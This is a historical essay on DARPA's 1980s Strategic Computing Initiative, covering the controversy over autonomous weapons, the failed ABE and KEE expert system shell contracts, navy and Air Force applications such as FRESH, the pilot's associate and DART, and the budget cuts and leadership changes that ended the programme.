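The plan is not entirely consistent about how much the applications could share. One chapter includes expert systems among the technologies that could become general software, largely independent of any application. Another cites them as an example of planning and reasoning, which "must be designed for each specific application". The two statements are compatible if applications differ only in their rules. But a vehicle avoiding a ditch and an admiral comparing battle plans may also need different ways of reasoning, and a shell that supports both is much harder to build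 than one for a single kind of problem.

### The public controversy

Most computer scientists welcomed the Initiative because it brought new money without taking any from existing projects. They doubted that it would meet its goals, but seem to have regarded that as DARPA's problem. One participant said at a conference in 1985, "Strategic Computing is already a success. We've got the money." The scientists' main worry was that the usual few universities would get most of the contracts.

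Two members of a Pentagon advisory panel had stronger doubts. DeLauer had asked the Defense Science Board to study military uses, with a panel led by Joshua Lederberg, whose algorithm had started DENDRAL. The panel endorsed DARPA's applications in December 1984, a year after Congress had approved the programme. But Frederick Brooks, who had led software development for IBM's System/360 computers, and Robert Everett, the president of MITRE, doubted that AI was as ready as the plan suggested. Everett thought the military needed a better understanding of its problems more than it needed faster computers. Brooks feared that the programme would waste "a generation of our brightest young scientists" on problems that were not ready to be solved.

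The main public opposition came from Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group that grew out of an email discussion of nuclear war at Xerox's Palo Alto centre in 1981. Three of its leaders, Severo Ornstein, Brian Cantwell Smith and Lucy Suchman, criticised the Initiative in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1984. According to *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020), they argued that an AI system, like any computer system, may behave wrongly in situations its designers did not foresee. They saw this as a basic limit on its reliability and concluded that nobody should rely on it for decisions that could have devastating results.

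DARPA also started from the problem of unforeseen situations but drew the opposite conclusion. Its plan describes a radar built to track aircraft automatically. The enemy, who had the same type of radar, sent planes in groups of four that suddenly split in four directions. The radar kept aiming at the midpoint between them and lost all four. Programmers at home took several days to correct the software and get it to the radar sites. DARPA argued that expert systems would adapt more easily, because people could change the systems' rules quickly and ask the systems to explain their reasoning.

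That is a good argument for expert systems over conventional software, but it does not resolve the critics' objection. People would still have to notice the failure and write a new rule, and by then the system might already have done something disastrous.

DARPA also replied that people would stay in charge, and that the pilot's associate would complement the pilot, not replace him. Pentagon officials told Congress that people and computers would be "collaborators" in controlling weapons, according to a news agency report by Schwartz on the programme's 1985 budget. Critics still spoke of "killer robots". The label was unfair as a description of the first land vehicle, which was for reconnaissance, but the critics' concern had a basis in the plan, which lists weapons delivery among the possible missions of such vehicles and describes future "completely autonomous" ones on long-range attack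 missions.

Many critics also believed that Strategic Computing was a cover for the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan to shoot down Soviet missiles, known as Star Wars. Reagan announced Star Wars on 23 March 1983, and DARPA first presented Strategic Computing to Congress three weeks later. Cooper said he had named both programs. In its plan for Strategic Computing, DARPA described missile defence as an extreme case in which commanders would have to rely almost completely on automated systems, and said that the battle management technology could support missile defence.

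Cooper made matters worse at a Senate hearing on missile defence. Senators Paul Tsongas and Joseph Biden asked whether a president would have time to decide before an automated system fired. Cooper dismissed the question as hypothetical and grew irritated when they persisted. Members of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility decided they did not want him in charge of Strategic Computing either.

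The Initiative had some links to Star Wars, although Gizmodo's *DARPA Tried to Build Skynet in the 1980s* reports that its senior people later insisted it had none. Its plan referred to missile defence, and in 1984 DARPA transferred its gallium arsenide chip work to the missile programme. But the evidence is against the Initiative having been a hidden budget for Star Wars, which had its own organisation and far more money, about $2 billion at the start. Cooper and DeLauer privately thought that Star Wars would not work, and Cooper moved as many of DARPA's missile defence projects into it as he could, to be rid of them.

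## What did the expert systems contracts deliver, and how was their funding cut?

DARPA paid two companies to build the general expert system shell that its military applications were supposed to share, and neither succeeded. DARPA had more success with expert systems designed for a single user, above all the navy. Budget cuts did little direct harm to this work. The two shell projects lost their support mainly because the man who took over DARPA's computing office in 1987 did not think a general shell was possible.

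### The 1984 competition

Ronald Ohlander, a naval officer with a doctorate in computer science, managed AI research at the computing office. He advertised for expert systems contractors on 21 February 1984, when the Initiative was about to raise the office's annual budget for AI research from $14 million to $44 million. He received fifty proposals and chose six after a panel reviewed them.

Five of the six projects dealt with particular features of expert systems. Stanford would study new architectures, the work that led to Cage and Poligon. The research company Bolt, Beranek and Newman would look for better ways to collect knowledge, and Ohio State University would work on explanations. The University of Massachusetts and General Electric would study reasoning under uncertainty. In the sixth project, Teknowledge would build a general shell. When Lynn Conway saw the list, she insisted on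 a second shell project, and Ohlander added IntelliCorp.

Three of the seven contracts therefore went to Feigenbaum's laboratory or to companies he had helped start. He had also recommended that IntelliCorp apply. By then he had resigned from both companies' boards because they had become competitors, but he remained a consultant to both.

Roland and Shiman conclude that the two companies' proposals were the best DARPA had, although the choices look like favouritism. They don't describe the losing proposals, so their conclusion is hard to check. They also consider both choices risky. Teknowledge had a good proposal but no record of building anything so complicated, and IntelliCorp's commercial shell, KEE, fell far short of what DARPA wanted.

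DARPA budgeted $1.81 million for Teknowledge over two years and gave IntelliCorp $1.29 million. IntelliCorp also received $2.8 million between 1985 and 1989 under a separate order for a planning language and work on military applications.

### ABE and KEE

Teknowledge called its shell ABE. Frederick Hayes-Roth, who led the project, compared it to the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain that organises the rest. Developers would be able to plug in components, such as a blackboard, a set of rules or existing software, and ABE would pass information between them. The components could be written in different programming languages.

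IntelliCorp planned to extend KEE so that it could reason about several hypothetical situations at once, make plans, schedule its own work and justify its conclusions. It would also have "truth maintenance", recording the assumptions behind each conclusion so that it could withdraw the conclusion if an assumption failed. Researchers had worked on all these features before, but nobody had tried to combine them in one program. IntelliCorp also had to help the Initiative's other contractors use the extended KEE.

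Allen Sears, a navy pilot turned computer scientist, supervised both contracts for DARPA. He seldom visited the companies, but about every six months he brought his contractors together to present their work to one another. They avoided embarrassing each other in front of him, so he had to judge their progress partly by how nervous the speaker was and whether the other researchers were paying attention.

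Sears decided that both companies had done enough to continue. In October 1986 he asked for $5.4 million for two more years of ABE, about three times the first award. DARPA also renewed IntelliCorp's contract.

ABE was late and lacked much of what Teknowledge had promised. Hayes-Roth concluded that, for now, combining different components would still require "intelligence on the part of developers", although a general shell was supposed to save them most of that work.

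Teknowledge also had trouble selling ABE. It had written the program in LISP, the usual language of AI research, but General Motors, one of its main investors, wanted expert systems in C, which was more widely used. DARPA would not pay for the conversion under the second contract, even though Kahn's draft plan of May 1983 had promised to support C. Teknowledge eventually did the work without the Initiative's money.

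Roland and Shiman write that Teknowledge never produced a version of ABE that worked on the Initiative's applications, but some of their own evidence is more favourable. Hayes-Roth told them that developers had used ABE to prototype a navy planning system and to assemble the pilot's associate. A DARPA contract document of September 1989 also describes tests of ABE in the pilot's associate and in an Army battle management project. ABE seems to have been useful for building prototypes but never to have become a finished product.

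IntelliCorp built a demonstration program called OPUS, which included a good part of what the company had promised. As a result, later versions of KEE could reason about hypothetical situations and explain their conclusions. But Richard Fikes, who led the research, left for Stanford in October 1987. According to Roland and Shiman, the remaining researchers each worked on their own part and nobody combined the parts. Conrad Bock, one of those researchers, did not remember the group losing focus.

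The company sold the resulting shell, World KEE, to a few customers and earned most of its income by designing custom systems on top of it. Teknowledge went back to consulting and custom software too.

Hayes-Roth's writing shows how far expectations fell. DARPA's planners had wanted systems with 30,000 rules, but his 1987 encyclopedia article gave the goal as 10,000 or more. In the 1992 edition, he made no predictions about speed and wrote that the field still had no theory of how to enlarge a rule-based system while keeping its behaviour understandable.

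### Systems for the navy and Air Force

The most successful application was the navy's battle management programme at Pearl Harbor, the headquarters of the Pacific Fleet. Its first expert system, FRESH, tracked which ships were ready for duty and helped the staff decide where to send them. The developers set up a test room near the headquarters and fed it the same data the headquarters received. Naval officers tried each version and told the developers what to change.

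The first prototype of FRESH was in the test room by June 1986. By 1987 the system could do in ninety minutes work that usually took the staff fifteen hours. That figure appears to come from DARPA's own reports, and Roland and Shiman don't say how anyone compared the quality of the results. The navy's routine use of FRESH by then is stronger evidence that it was useful. The Good Science Project, a group that studies how governments fund research, argues that the test room made adoption easier, because the system was already installed and working on real data when the navy had to decide.

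The navy had planned five expert systems for Pearl Harbor. A second, CASES, which compared the strength of American and enemy forces, was also in full use by the late 1980s. Work on the other three did not begin until 1988, and Roland and Shiman say the programme ended with only two working expert systems.

A separate system aboard the *Carl Vinson* warned of threats to the ships around the carrier. It was too slow to keep up with events, but the navy found it useful enough to take on a six-month tour in the western Pacific. Its developers at Carnegie Mellon had no security clearances, so they could not see the secret information in its knowledge base. They wrote the software with invented data, sent it to the navy twice a year, and found out afterwards how well it had worked.

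The pilot's associate came closer to the original idea of several expert systems working together. It had five, for planning the mission, monitoring the aircraft, assessing the situation, choosing tactics and communicating with the pilot. In 1986 DARPA awarded $13.2 million to a team under Lockheed and $8.8 million to one under McDonnell Aircraft. Both companies added their own money because they hoped to win the contract for the Air Force's next fighter.

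Lockheed demonstrated its system in a simulated cockpit in March 1988. The program dealt with a stuck fuel valve, revised the mission plan and advised the pilot on evasive action. But it needed 180 minutes to do the computing for a 30-minute flight. McDonnell's system performed poorly, and its contract ended in 1990.

Lockheed's engineers also found that the five expert systems sometimes gave the pilot conflicting advice, because each had its own objective. Better rules in any one system could not have solved this. According to the Good Science Project, the engineers responded with a "plan and goal graph", which helped the program infer what the pilot was trying to do and choose advice that fitted.

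No pilot's associate had entered service by the end of the 1990s. Carl Lizza, an Air Force officer who helped manage the project, blamed DARPA's decision, soon after the successful demonstration, to tell the Air Force to stop experimenting and produce something ready for an existing aircraft. The engineers chose safer technology as a result. The final demonstration in June 1992 was officially an "unqualified success", but Lizza thought the cockpit displays were "anything but intelligent or intuitive".

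In a 1991 paper, however, Lizza and his colleague Sheila Banks had described deeper technical problems. They wrote that the project "often needed nonexistent technology to implement the design", including better ways to reason under uncertainty and to model what a pilot was thinking. The two explanations are compatible, because the engineers still had unsolved research problems when DARPA asked them for a finished product.

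The Army's land vehicle, mainly a test of computer vision, avoided obstacles in trials in 1987. But the Army had never shown much interest in it, and DARPA cancelled it soon afterwards.

### The budget cuts

Saul Amarel, an AI researcher from Rutgers University, took over the computing office from Kahn in September 1985. In 1986 he merged it with another DARPA office to form the Information Science and Technology Office. He had accepted the job on the promise of a $192 million budget, which he never received.

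To reduce the federal deficit, Congress passed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which Reagan signed in December 1985. The act imposed automatic cuts across the government. Reagan exempted military personnel and Star Wars, so the rest of the Defense Department had to absorb their share of the cuts.

DARPA's leaders also had other priorities. James Tegnalia, the acting director when Amarel arrived, preferred weapons to computers and held back money intended for Amarel's office. In 1987 DARPA spent $100 million on a proposed aircraft that might be able to fly into orbit, almost as much as it spent on the whole Initiative.

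| Fiscal year | Planned or requested | Actual funding |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | $95 million in the original plan | $68.2 million |
| 1986 | $142 million requested from Congress | $116 million, including $12 million that Congress reserved for a computing centre at Syracuse University |
| 1987 | $124 million sought by Amarel | $102.3 million |
| 1988 | $150 million in the original plan | $132 million, the highest of any year |

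(These are Roland and Shiman's main figures. DARPA's annual reports have lower ones for two of the years, $62.9 million for 1985 and $115 million for 1988.)

The shortfall in 1985 came largely from moving the gallium arsenide chip work and other projects to Star Wars, not from cutting AI. Even during 1986, the Initiative's AI funding fell only about 8%, from $21.5 million to $19.8 million, and it rose to $22.9 million in 1987. Funding for computer architecture fell from about $40 million to $25 million in 1986, and to less than $21 million in 1987.

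Some people who worked on the Initiative believed that the cuts explained why it had not achieved more. That is plausible for the parallel computers, and the cuts affected expert systems indirectly, since some applications never received the expected fast machines. But the cuts do not explain why the shells failed. The office's spending on expert systems rose from $3.6 million in 1986 to $5.2 million in 1988, and a faster computer would not have helped Teknowledge fit ABE's components together.

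### Amarel's doubts and Schwartz's decision

Amarel supported the Initiative but doubted that general AI systems were feasible. "There's no single universal mechanism for problem solving," he said later. He thought the right method depended on what one knew about a problem and how one represented it. He wanted designs suited to particular classes of problem, with tools for moving a design from one problem to another. He gave shells less attention but allowed both companies' contracts to continue.

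Jack Schwartz, a mathematician and computer scientist from New York University, succeeded him in the autumn of 1987. In an encyclopedia article that year, Schwartz had argued that AI had not yet found "any unifying principles of self organization". He thought expert systems succeeded by narrowing the problem until clever, specialised programming could solve it. If he was right, building a good medical program gave little reason to expect that a good naval one could be built, and there was little general technique to put into a shell. He thought researchers might have to build many separate systems, each for a particular kind of reasoning.

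Schwartz accepted that AI was possible in principle, but he did not believe DARPA funding could produce the ideas it still lacked. He compared the attempt to rowing to the moon, which would fail with any number of rowers. He preferred to spend DARPA's limited money on technologies that were already advancing quickly, which he thought meant parallel computers.

On his first trip to the west coast as head of the office, Schwartz summoned the contractors one at a time to a hotel dining hall. Each had to stand at the far end of the room and justify their project in fifteen minutes or less. Fikes called it "Kafkaesque" and thought Schwartz had come to kill the programmes. Hayes-Roth remembered him arriving with "his knife out".

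Schwartz let the two shell contracts run to their end, but told Teknowledge and IntelliCorp that they would not receive all the money they needed to finish and would get no further support afterward. Whatever they were going to produce had to be ready by the end of fiscal 1990. He cut spending on expert systems to $3 million by that year. The office's total budget for AI and robotics fell from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989.

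Researchers at Carnegie Mellon had a similar experience when they showed Schwartz measurements of their progress in speech recognition, navigation and language, and he replied that he saw no new ideas. Even so, he increased funding for speech research and for Carnegie Mellon's own driverless vehicle, and he began funding neural networks and machine learning. He objected to particular approaches, and he liked expert systems least.

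Robert Simpson, one of the office's AI managers, answered with a list of more than eighty AI systems in use or at the prototype stage. He said that the price of one bomber would pay for ten years of AI research. Schwartz was not persuaded. The list showed that AI programs could be useful, as FRESH was, but he had complained that success with one program did little to help anyone build the next.

The failure of the shells fits Schwartz's argument, and Amarel, who was much more sympathetic to AI, had reached a similar view about general systems. But it is not independent evidence for the argument, because Schwartz helped cause the failure. Fikes left IntelliCorp within weeks of Schwartz's arrival, looking for more stable funding, and both companies were only partway through their second contracts.

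The companies did get some benefit from the work. Hayes-Roth and his colleagues published widely and made contacts that helped Teknowledge when it returned to consulting. Bock said his years on KEE had given him the equivalent of a doctorate. He blamed the end of such research on an American preference for quick results, and thought Japanese companies were more patient. Both firms outlived most of the AI start-ups of the early 1980s, although Teknowledge had to merge with another company in 1989.

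Feigenbaum's laboratory seems to have come through this period more easily. Its contract for parallel expert systems was due to run until 1990, and its researchers were still publishing results from the project in 1991. Feigenbaum thought Schwartz had treated him fairly, and they stayed on good terms. Roland and Shiman give no yearly figures for the laboratory, so it is unclear whether its DARPA funding fell with the rest of the expert systems budget.

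### DART and the end of the Initiative

Schwartz left in September 1989. His successor, Barry Boehm, was a software engineer who had also been sceptical of AI. Feigenbaum, McCarthy and other AI leaders visited him and convinced him that the field could not do without DARPA's money. Boehm restored the funding that Schwartz had cut, though for more modest projects.

One of these was DART, which helped the military plan how to move troops and equipment. Planners had to choose ships and aircraft, decide how to load and route them, and look for bottlenecks, mostly by hand, which could take weeks for a large move. DART used expert systems to reduce this to hours, and could produce several alternative plans. It was still a proposal in March 1990, but the military used it to move an Army corps from Germany to the Persian Gulf before the war with Iraq.

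Roland and Shiman repeat a claim that DART's contribution to the Gulf War justified everything the Initiative had spent on AI. They do not say who made the claim or how much DART saved. The Initiative paid for DART, which Boehm chose as one of its last applications. At the 1986 and 1987 rate of about $20 million a year, its AI research would have cost roughly $200 million over ten years. Faster planning could be worth that much in a war, but checking this would require an estimate of what the same move would have cost using the old methods.

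By then the Initiative was giving way to a larger programme. Stephen Squires, who ran DARPA's work on parallel computers, wanted a machine that could perform a trillion operations a second, and he increasingly saw it as mainly for scientific and engineering calculations. In 1987 he helped write a White House strategy for high-performance computing, which borrowed much of the Initiative's approach but left out AI and emphasised computer networks. Congress passed a law based on that strategy in 1991.

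DARPA let the Initiative fade without announcing its end. It published no annual reports after 1988, and its director did not mention the Initiative by name at the 1990 budget hearings. In an unpublished plan for a second phase, machine intelligence was no longer a separate goal but part of software. In 1991 DARPA split the computing office into one part for AI and software and another for Squires's computers.

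The Initiative formally ended on 30 June 1993. DARPA's accounts, which Roland obtained through a freedom of information request, show a total cost of $1,000,417,775.68. Congress never asked DARPA to report on what the spending had achieved.
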